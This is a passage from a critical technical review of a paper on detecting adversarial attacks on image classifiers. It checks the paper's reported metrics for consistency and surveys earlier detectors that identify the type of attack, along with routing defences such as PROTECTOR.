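| Without the instability measures | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary output instead of evidential | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| No defence | 80.2% | 82.3% |

Several of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with its description of the system. Taken at face value, the results are respectable across a wide range of attacks. SemantiGAN contributes 4.6 points of AUROC, but replacing the evidential output lowers AUROC by 6.3 points, so the discriminator isn't the most important part of the system by the paper's own figures.

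### Six categories from clean images

Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained the final classifier only on clean images and that it detects attacks as departures from normal behaviour. Training this way is reasonable for a detector that outputs only "normal" or "abnormal", but it doesn't explain how the classifier learned to tell a patch from a rotation.

The loss function makes the problem clearer. The version that Sensoy and colleagues preferred, which AEGIS appears to use, is

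$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A further penalty pulls the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. If every training image is clean, "clean" is always the correct class. The classifier can then make the loss as small as it likes by giving "clean" a large amount of evidence and the other categories none, whatever the five numbers are. With 94 units of evidence for "clean", for example, it would give that category a probability of 95%.

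This training would not link a high flip score to any particular attack. A classifier that always answered "clean" would be right on one sixth of the test images. Its total evidence might happen to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, and $u$ could then reveal that there was an attack, but not which one.

Most likely, either the final classifier was trained on labelled attacks or the category comes from SemantiGAN. Either would contradict part of the paper. Attacks also influenced the system through the validation set, which included 10,000 attacked images and was used for tuning and for deciding when to stop training.

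### Where the discriminator's answer goes

The paper's pseudocode for assigning an image to a category first computes SemantiGAN's prediction but never uses it. The final classifier receives only the five instability measures, which come from the ordinary classifier's responses to the image and its copies. If the system worked this way, removing SemantiGAN would change neither the category nor the uncertainty, so the AUROC could not fall from 92.1% to 87.5%.

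The abstract suggests a different arrangement, in which SemantiGAN filters out suspicious images and passes only the rest to the later stages. That would explain the fall. But in the main description of the system, every image goes through all three stages, and Boughdiri and colleagues don't explain how they count images that the filter rejects. The discriminator may really account for the 4.6 points, but it isn't clear how.

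Two other rows of the comparison are similarly unclear. Without the instability measures, the final classifier has no input, yet its accuracy is 87.4%. Without the altered copies, the original has nothing to be compared with, so only its entropy could be informative. Both versions must have used some replacement for the missing part that the paper doesn't describe.

It is also unclear what makes SemantiGAN a GAN, since as described it is an ordinary image classifier with six classes. Boughdiri and colleagues mention a generator once, to say that it has the same kind of architecture as the discriminator. They give no loss for it and don't say what happens to the images it makes. The discriminator has no output for generated images and trains with categorical cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier with several classes.

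The formula for the optimal discriminator still applies to this discriminator. Half of the training images were clean. If the other half were evenly divided among the five attacks, the ideal probability of "clean" equals the score that a single-output discriminator would ideally give after training on an equal mix of those attacks. In theory, the six outputs let the discriminator name the attack but don't help it separate clean images from attacked ones. In practice, learning the categories might still help the network find better features. Testing this would require training a second SemantiGAN on the same images with only the labels "clean" and "adversarial", which the paper doesn't do.

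### Detecting an attack and naming it

A classifier with six categories can detect an attack and still give it the wrong name. If it labels a PGD image "FGSM", an operator can still reject the image, but if it labels a rotated image "clean", the attack gets through. A confusion matrix would separate these errors by showing how many images of each category received each label. Boughdiri and colleagues don't give one, so interpreting their accuracy figures depends on knowing what they count as correct.

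The paper defines accuracy as the share of correct answers over six categories, but the reported figure may count only the choice between clean and adversarial. SemantiGAN catches 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejects 3.8% of clean ones. On the test set, this means it handles 44,800 attacked and 9,620 clean images correctly out of 60,000, or 90.7%, which is also the reported accuracy of the full system. The match could be a coincidence, but a system that also had to name the attack correctly would probably score lower.

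The entropy figures support the same conclusion. Boughdiri and colleagues report an average entropy of 1.45 for the final classifier's predictions on PGD images. The maximum, for six equal probabilities, is 1.79, so the classifier usually spreads its probability widely. An average entropy of 1.45 implies that the most probable category receives at most about 53% on average. The paper also reports a calibration error of 6.1% for these images, so the average confidence can differ from the accuracy by at most 6.1 percentage points. The classifier could then name at most about 59% of PGD images correctly, but the paper states an accuracy of 93.0%.

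These figures are consistent if the accuracy and calibration error refer to detection and the entropy refers to the six categories. They are also consistent if the entropy comes from the ordinary classifier's object labels. In either case, the paper may not report how often AEGIS names an attack correctly.

If accuracy does measure detection, 90.7% is only 7.4 points better than calling every image adversarial, which would score 83.3% because five sixths of the test images are attacked. The AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacked images.

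The Brier score of 0.089 that the paper reports for the full system also cannot be right for this test set. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so the score for six groups of equal size must be the average of their scores. Clean images score 0.087 and the five attacks score between 0.118 and 0.134, which gives an average of 0.120. A test set with about 5% attacked images would produce a score of 0.089, but 83% of the images in this one are attacked.

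### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If $r$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are adversarial, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

SemantiGAN's rates imply 44,800 correct alarms and 380 false ones on the test set, a precision of 99.2%, but Boughdiri and colleagues report 93.4%. At the same rates, equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in their validation set, would give 95.9%. A precision of 93.4% would require about three attacked images for every five clean ones.

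They may have averaged the precision differently. Averaging it over the "clean" and "adversarial" verdicts gives 82%, not 93.4%. An average over the five attack categories could be 93.4%, because every PGD image labelled "FGSM" would then count as a false alarm for FGSM. But the recall of 89.6% might also be an average over the categories, in which case the true detection rate would be higher.

The discrepancy matters less than the test set's mix of clean and attacked images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 90 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones per 100,000 images, a precision of about 2.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, roughly 40 times lower than it is. If a camera took ten frames a second, the detector would reject a clean one about every 2.6 seconds on average.

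The later stages might remove many of these false alarms, or add to them. Boughdiri and colleagues give no false positive rate for the full system, so its precision in ordinary use can't be calculated.

### How new the unseen attacks are

Boughdiri and colleagues call their combination of PGD with rotation and scaling a "zero-day" attack, a term for an attack the defender has never seen. They excluded the combined images from training, but SemantiGAN had trained on PGD and on geometric attacks separately, so only the combination was new.

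The AUROC of 86.5% for the combined attack is lower than for either PGD or geometric attacks alone, although one might expect two traces to be easier to detect than one. Perhaps rotating the image after PGD blurs the pixel noise, but the paper doesn't give the order of the two changes. It reports that entropy was 0.91 higher than for known attacks, but its own figures are 1.48 for the new attack and between 1.12 and 1.45 for the known ones, a difference of at most 0.36.

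A stronger test would leave out a whole category of attack, for example by training SemantiGAN on everything except geometric attacks and then checking whether AEGIS flags a rotated image. AEGIS would have no correct name for that attack, so it should give a high $u$. Boughdiri and colleagues don't report such a test. They mention AUROCs of about 84% to 86% on AutoAttack, CW and DeepFool from "previous evaluations", but give no details of the experiments. If accurate, these results suggest that AEGIS transfers fairly well to other pixel attacks, but they don't show whether it can detect unfamiliar semantic ones.

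The test with a different victim model is clearer. AEGIS worked with ResNet-18, while the attacks targeted ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. The AUROC for ResNet-50 attacks was 91.2% on FGSM and 89.1% on PGD, and for DenseNet-121 attacks it was 90.3% and 88.2%. These figures are about 5 or 6 points below the main results, a modest loss compared with some of the detectors that rely on a victim's internal features. However, an attack computed for ResNet-50 may not fool ResNet-18, and the paper doesn't say whether the test included images that failed to do so.

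In an experiment on ImageNet-128, which has larger images, AEGIS had an AUROC of 89.7%. Boughdiri and colleagues call this result preliminary and don't say whether they retrained AEGIS for the new images. If they did, the result shows that the design works on another dataset, but not that a detector trained on one dataset works on another.

All these results also depend on how strong the attacks were, but the paper doesn't give the sizes of the pixel changes and patches or the angles of rotation. It doesn't mention any harmlessly rotated images among the clean ones either, so SemantiGAN may simply have learned to recognise rotation.

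### Whether low evidence reveals an attack

The argument for the evidential stage is that attacked images should produce little evidence and therefore a high $u$. Early results supported this. When Sensoy and colleagues attacked several networks with FGSM, their own network was much less confident in its wrong answers than the others.

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) reported a different result for PGD. It tested four kinds of network that output Dirichlet distributions, including the evidential one, and none detected the attack reliably. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network's area under the curve of precision against detection rate was between 42% and 48%. Guessing would give 50% with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The largest changes to the images were the hardest to detect. Some attacked images received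 more evidence than the originals, because the attack had moved them well inside the region of a wrong class.

These networks took pixels as input, whereas the evidential stage in AEGIS receives only the five instability measures, so the failure may not carry over. But those measures have a similar weakness. If an attack moves an image far enough into the wrong class, all ten copies may keep the wrong label, making the flip score zero. An adaptive attacker could aim for this, and the paper includes no adaptive test.

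The meaning of $u$ is also in dispute. Boughdiri and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which should shrink as a network learns from more data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of evidential methods the ideal output doesn't depend on the amount of training data. For several of these methods, the ideal total is $S = K + 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a weight in the loss that the designer chooses. With six classes and a weight of 0.1, $u$ would be 0.375 whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. This formula doesn't hold for the loss AEGIS uses, but the general result does.

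Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that they can detect these well despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, similarly argue that the uncertainty is relative, not absolute. A relative measure can still work for AEGIS, because a detector only needs $u$ to be higher for attacked images than for clean ones. But the AEGIS paper never shows that it is. The paper says it will report average values of $u$ but reports entropy instead, and it gives no threshold for $u$ and no share of images rejected.

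### The missing comparison

C-EDL is the detector most similar to the later stages of AEGIS. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) introduced it in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* because evidential networks make overconfident errors on attacked images. C-EDL makes several altered versions of an image, measures how much the predictions for them conflict, and reduces the evidence when the conflict is high. Its uncertainty can therefore rise in cases like the last row of the worked example, where plain $u$ stays low.

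Boughdiri and colleagues write that C-EDL lacks a way to analyse how predictions respond to transformations, but Barker and colleagues say the method works by doing this analysis. The AEGIS paper includes C-EDL only in its table of capabilities and gives no detection rate for it. Running both systems on the same attacked images would have shown whether the discriminator adds anything to an evidential classifier that already compares altered copies of an image.

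Other researchers would struggle to run that comparison without the attack settings. No public code, revised version or published reply seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

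## Why few detectors name the type of attack

AEGIS sorts images into six categories. Boughdiri and colleagues present this as unusual, writing that most existing methods only classify images as clean or adversarial. They support this with a table comparing AEGIS with nine earlier methods. But they chose the nine themselves, and the table omits at least six systems from 2021 and 2022 that name the type of attack or provide a test for doing so. None of the six uses a GAN discriminator.

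### Systems that name attacks

Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021), in *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to identify the type of attack from the victim classifier's output alone. They attacked several image classifiers, collected the probabilities the classifiers assigned to 1,000 object classes, and trained a random forest on them. The forest had trouble even telling attacked images from clean ones. They had expected the attack types to be easy to recover, because each attack optimises something different.

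Moayeri and Feizi (2021) introduced SimCat in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. It works from the image itself, using SimCLR, a network trained without labels to represent altered copies of a photograph similarly. SimCLR turns each image into 2,048 numbers. One linear classifier uses these numbers to separate clean images from attacked ones, and another uses them to sort attacked images into eight types. Two of the eight are semantic, namely Laidlaw and Feizi's colour functions and the smooth warps known as spatially transformed adversarial examples. The classifier that names attacks has no "clean" category, so the attack must already have been detected by other means.

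Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built *TCAB*, a benchmark of 1.5 million attacks on text classifiers. The attacks misspell or replace words, for instance to make a classifier mistake a negative film review for a positive one. They trained one set of models to detect attacks and another to identify which of eleven attacks, if any, had altered a text. Human raters found that only about two thirds of a sample of altered texts had kept their original label, so many of the texts don't meet the definition of an adversarial example. One attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which makes the review positive for people too.

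*Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the system most like AEGIS. A U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size, first estimates the change an attacker added. A second network then classifies that estimate as PGD, Carlini-Wagner (CW) or DeepFool. Dong and colleagues call the second network a discriminator, but the U-Net isn't trained to fool it, so it is effectively an ordinary classifier. They present the results as confusion matrices and conclude that each attack leaves a characteristic texture, whichever classifier it targeted.

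Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, test only whether PGD or a closely related attack produced an image. Their method tries to continue the attack by taking six more gradient steps from the input, and measures how closely the gradients at the different steps agree. The gradients agree more if the image has already gone through many such steps. Zhou and Patel argue that this happens because the attack has moved the image to a region where the classifier behaves more linearly. A support vector machine then decides from two numbers that summarise the agreement.

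The table gives results for the systems with a reported overall figure. SimCat's results come from training on 100 examples of each attack.

| System | Possible names | Detection | Naming | Guessing the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciolino and colleagues | 5 attacks | 66% | 37% | 20% |
| Moayeri and Feizi | 8 attacks | 79.2% | 58.1% | 12.5% |
| Asthana and colleagues | 11 attacks and "clean" | 91.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
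| Zhou and Patel | PGD-like or not | – | 70% to 75% | 50% |

Zhou and Patel's result is weaker than it looks. Only five of the 14 attacks in their test were PGD-like, so a system that always answered "not PGD-like" would have scored 64%. With ResNet-18 as the victim, their method recognised about 32% of PGD-like images and gave the same label to about 2% of the others. When it labelled an image PGD-like, it was right about 89% of the time on this test set. The share of PGD-like images it recognised depended heavily on the size of the change, reaching 80% for the largest changes, 16/255.

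More recent work of this kind seems scarce. Boughdiri and colleagues cite a 2025 system called AttackTracer, but its title describes tracing an attack's location rather than naming its type.

Detectors that name the type of attack exist, but they seem to be uncommon. Asthana and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset for identifying attacks on text, and Dong and colleagues describe detection as generally a two-class problem. Both groups, like Boughdiri and colleagues, were presenting an alternative and had a reason to stress its novelty. None of the three counted how many such detectors exist.

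The category claim is narrower because it covers only semantic attacks and discriminator-based detectors. SimCat has two semantic categories but no discriminator. Dong and colleagues use what they call a discriminator, but all three of their categories are pixel attacks. Their system would be a counterexample only if "semantic" were used as loosely as in the AEGIS paper, which lists PGD, a pixel attack, among its semantic categories.

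None of these papers investigates why so few detectors name the type of attack. Asthana and colleagues document two likely reasons, that naming is difficult and that benchmarks don't measure it. Another possible reason, the need for labelled examples, follows from how the systems train. Designers may also often have no use for a name, or the usual names may fit the attacks poorly. These last two reasons are inferences, though some of the experiments support the second.

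### When a yes or no is enough

A detector that only rejects images doesn't need to identify the attack. In the shuttle scenario of Boughdiri and colleagues, the vehicle slows down or stops when the uncertainty score is too high, whatever category AEGIS assigns to the image.

Knowing the type of attack can help a defender who wants to do more than reject the image. Moayeri and Feizi suggest using it to choose a defence made for that attack and to learn something about the attacker. Ciolino and colleagues would use it to learn which attacks a system faces most often, so that its developers can train the classifier against those. Asthana and colleagues hope it will help uncover the people behind misinformation or abuse campaigns. The type of attack alone wouldn't identify anyone, since many people can download the same software, but it could link incidents that otherwise look unrelated.

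Zhou and Patel give the clearest example of a repair that depends on the type of attack. PGD-like attacks lower the probability of the correct class, often so far that it becomes the least likely class. Once the detector recognises such an attack, the system can answer with the class that the classifier ranks as least likely. This raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.4% to 36.7% on Swin, then a recent type of image classifier. It gave almost no improvement on ResNet-152, because the correct class was rarely the least likely there.

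The same rule does harm when the detector gets the type wrong. The detector for Swin wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images, and the rule would give each of those the label that the classifier found least plausible.

Other repair methods work without knowing the type of attack. Dong and colleagues use a U-Net to estimate the change an attack made to an image, then subtract it. On ImageNet, this raised ResNet50's accuracy from 5.8% to 52.6%, compared with 62.5% on clean images. They trained the U-Net on all three attacks together, and the repair doesn't use the discriminator's output. Knowing the type may still improve the result, as it did for the specialised repair networks of Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk.

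### Names depend on known attacks

A classifier needs labelled examples of an attack to learn its name. A detector that names attack types must therefore be trained on known attacks, a dependence that other designers avoid by training on clean images only.

Naming also seems to need more examples than detection does. Moayeri and Feizi trained SimCat with different numbers of examples of each attack:

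| Examples per attack | Detection | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.5% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 32.8% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 76.5% | 48.9% |
| 100 | 79.2% | 58.1% |

Going from 50 examples to 100 added about 9 percentage points to naming but fewer than 3 to detection. Naming was still improving quickly, so this method could probably do better than 58.1% with more examples. But a defender who has just met a new attack may have only a handful.

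Asthana and colleagues explicitly assume that the list of attacks is known and finite. They argue that many attackers will use whatever is most convenient, such as a public implementation, instead of inventing an attack. This is reasonable for spam or online abuse, where most attackers put in little effort, but less so for a vehicle or an identity check, where one determined attacker could be enough to cause harm.

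A detector could also have an "unknown" output for attacks that fit none of its categories. The uncertainty score in AEGIS could serve this purpose. Boughdiri and colleagues report how well AEGIS detects some unfamiliar attacks, but not how often it would label one unknown.

Moayeri and Feizi tested SimCat on unfamiliar attacks by leaving out each of eight attacks in turn and training its detector on 20 examples of each of the other seven. Among the semantic attacks, it was 74.6% accurate on the colour functions and 66.1% on the smooth warps, compared with an average of 71.1% over all eight attacks. On CW it did no better than guessing. A detector can therefore flag a semantic attack it has never seen, though not very reliably. These were also strong attacks, because Moayeri and Feizi used the largest of three limits on the size of the change wherever they had a choice.

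The experiment tested only whether SimCat detected the unfamiliar attack. Its naming classifier would still have had to pick one of the names it had been trained on. A designer could combine the two classifiers and label an attack "unknown" when the detector flags an image but no name gets a high probability. Moayeri and Feizi don't try this, and the method would fail whenever the naming classifier gave a wrong name a high probability.

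### Names describe the algorithm

The usual categories are names of algorithms, but a detector receives only the image that an algorithm has produced. Two algorithms can produce very similar images, or even the same one. If PGD starts from the clean image and takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, its formula becomes

$$x^{1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\big) = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$$

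If PGD takes only one step from the original image and stays inside the allowed region, the projection changes nothing and the result is exactly FGSM. PGD normally takes many steps, but nothing in the image determines how many steps an attack must take to be called PGD rather than FGSM.

Zhou and Patel's experiments show some of this overlap. They count FGSM as not PGD-like because it takes only one step, but with Swin as the victim model, their method classified 27% of FGSM images as PGD-like, compared with 49% of PGD images and under 2% of CW images.

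Ciolino and colleagues' results for each attack support the same conclusion. FGM is the version of FGSM that limits the $L_2$ size of the change. The last two columns show how often the forest was right when it named that attack, and how many of the attack's images it named correctly.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Names that were right | Images named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.1 | 77% | 57% |
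| DeepFool | 5 ($L_2$) | 50% | 38% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 21% | 35% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 5 | 21% | 26% |
| FGM | 5 ($L_2$) | 18% | 27% |

The forest's labels for FGSM, FGM and the $L_2$ version of PGD were correct about as often as guesses would be. The forest did much better on the $L_\infty$ version of PGD, but that attack could change each pixel value about three times as much as FGSM. It may have distinguished this attack by the size of the change rather than by the algorithm. If so, an attacker could change the label by choosing a different limit on the size.

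One name can also cover different programs. *TCAB* includes two implementations of the TextBugger attack, from two software packages. On long film reviews, one succeeded in 79% of attempts and the other in 57%. Asthana and colleagues merged them into one category, so their twelve attack programs became eleven attacks. That was sensible, but it shows that the categories are partly a matter of convention.

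Combined attacks are hard to name because two names are correct. An image that has gone through PGD and then a rotation is both a PGD image and a geometric one. The probabilities AEGIS assigns to its six categories must add up to one, so strong evidence for both can look like doubt about each. A separate yes-or-no output for every kind of change would avoid this. Boughdiri and colleagues note a related difficulty, that different types of attack may have similar semantic characteristics, and give it as a reason for not relying on the discriminator alone.

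Broader families of attack might fit the images better. For text, Asthana and colleagues propose predicting properties of an attack, such as whether it changes characters or whole words and how much access to the victim model it needs. For images, the equivalent would be categories that describe what happened to the picture, such as pixel noise, patches, colour changes and warps. AEGIS already has categories like these for patch, functional and geometric attacks, but it splits pixel noise into FGSM and PGD.

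There is little evidence on whether broader families are easier to recognise. The nearest comparison is another experiment by Moayeri and Feizi, on poisoned training images. With ten examples of each type of poison, SimCat named the right one of five types 52.4% of the time, and the right one of two broad families 68.9% of the time. Guessing would give 20% and 50%, so both results were roughly 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The higher accuracy came from having fewer options. But these families are based on how the poison works, specifically whether it responds to a hidden trigger, and families based on visible traces might be easier to recognise.

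### Naming is harder than detecting

Asthana and colleagues call naming the type of attack much more difficult than detecting one. Part of the reason is logical. If "clean" is one of the possible answers, every correct answer is also a correct detection result, but a system can detect an attack and still name the wrong type. Its accuracy at naming therefore can't exceed its accuracy at detection.

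The accuracies make the gap look larger than it is, though, because guessing is much less successful with twelve options than with two. If $a$ is the accuracy and $g$ the accuracy of guessing, the share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score is

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

For the text attacks, this gives 83% for detection and 64% for naming. SimCat, with 100 examples of each attack, gets 58% and 52%, and the random forest of Ciolino and colleagues gets 32% and 21%. Naming is harder in all three cases, but only slightly for SimCat. With five examples of each attack, SimCat's figures fall to 37% and 17%, so a lack of examples caused much of its difficulty with naming.

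Accurate detection doesn't guarantee accurate naming either. Against the same type of victim model, the best detector in *TCAB* was 91.8% accurate on tweets about climate change and 92.8% on comments from Wikipedia. The best naming accuracy was 80.4% on the tweets but only 56.7% on the comments. Readers therefore can't learn much about how well a system names attacks from a paper that reports only how well it detects them.

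Most benchmarks don't measure whether a detector can name the type of attack. Asthana and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks for attacks on text focus exclusively on robustness, meaning how well a classifier copes with the attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) does the same for images. It tests 16 defences against many types of attack and ranks them by how well they withstand them. Naming the attack doesn't raise a detector's place in such a ranking, and its designer has no standard figure for comparing this ability with that of other systems.

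This obstacle is the easiest to remove. *TCAB* can be extended with new attacks and victim models, and the software for adding them is public. An image benchmark built the same way would also need some attacks that appear only in the test set. Without them, a system that assigns every unfamiliar attack to a known category could still score well.

### Sending each image to a specialist

The best case for naming attacks comes from a system that uses the attack's name to choose which of several classifiers labels an image, instead of rejecting the image.

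The idea of naming the type of attack responds to a weakness of adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that such defences typically suit one type of change to the input and sometimes make a classifier more vulnerable to others. They prove that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting, where a single classifier that has to resist every type of change resists each one less well than a classifier trained for that type alone.

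Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, therefore keep the specialists separate. Their system, PROTECTOR, has two stages. A type classifier $C$ decides what kind of change an image contains, and the image then goes to a classifier $M_i$ that has trained against changes of kind $i$. The answer of the whole system is

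$$h(x) = M_{C(x)}(x)$$

The main experiments use three kinds of change, whose size is limited under $L_\infty$, $L_2$ or $L_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes). These categories describe the change, not the algorithm that produced it.

Maini and colleagues tested the system against the union of the three, so the attacker may use any of them on any image. Tramèr and Boneh define the corresponding error rate as the error against an attacker who picks the worst change for each image. If $S_i$ is the set of allowed changes of kind $i$, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it is

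$$\mathcal{R}^{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_i\,\max_{r\in S_i}\,\ell\big(f(x+r),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Error against the union counts an image as an error if any of the three kinds of change fools the classifier, which is stricter than averaging over the kinds. Suppose each kind fools the classifier on 20% of images. The average error is 20%, but the error against the union can range from 20%, if all three fool it on the same images, to 60%, if no two fool it on the same image.

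On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR did over 5% better against the union of attacks than earlier defences based on adversarial training. Maini and colleagues also report large gains when they added smooth warps and colour changes, which makes PROTECTOR the second of the six systems, after SimCat, to cover semantic attacks.

An attacker could fool the type classifier so that the image goes to the wrong specialist. Maini and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, because the same limited change must then fool both stages.

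Suppose an attacker may shift each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. The attacker would normally shift nearly all of them, and the $L_\infty$ specialist has trained on such changes. To reach the $L_1$ specialist, the attacker might have to imitate a typical $L_1$ attack, which changes only a few numbers. If the attacker shifts 1% of the numbers within the same limit, the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that the effect on a weighted sum falls to about a hundredth, unless those numbers have unusually large weights. The image would reach the wrong specialist, but the change would be too weak to fool it.

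The argument holds only if the defender knows the possible kinds of change and trains a specialist for each. The kinds must also leave different traces at the sizes the attacker can use. Maini and colleagues prove that the traces differ for a toy task, and their experiments support this for real images.

Fooling the type classifier must also take more than a tiny change. Otherwise, the attacker could use nearly all of the allowed change to fool the specialist. Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST give some reason for concern, since fooling both the digit classifier and a separate binary detector took changes only about 13% larger than fooling the digit classifier alone. But that attack only needed the detector to output "clean", whereas an attacker who fools PROTECTOR's type classifier must still fool another classifier trained against attacks.

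Some mistakes by the type classifier are harmless. A very small change can lie within the limits of two specialists, and either should be able to handle it. A clean image can go to any specialist that labels clean images well. PROTECTOR can therefore tolerate naming errors better than a detector, and it raises no false alarms that would stop a vehicle.

Type classifiers also face a limit that none can overcome. Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of change mutually exclusive if no model can do better than guessing when its error is averaged across both. With two object classes, this means an average error of at least 50%. PROTECTOR's two stages together form a model, so the limit applies to them too. Separate specialists can help only where the changed image still has enough information to tell which kind of change was made, or to label the image correctly without knowing.

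More recent work on a different kind of system suggests that the first stage should be tested separately. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied systems that pass each input either to a main model or to one of several experts. They report that small changes to inputs can send them to the wrong expert or overload a particular expert. These systems don't sort inputs by type of attack, but like PROTECTOR, they depend on a routing decision.
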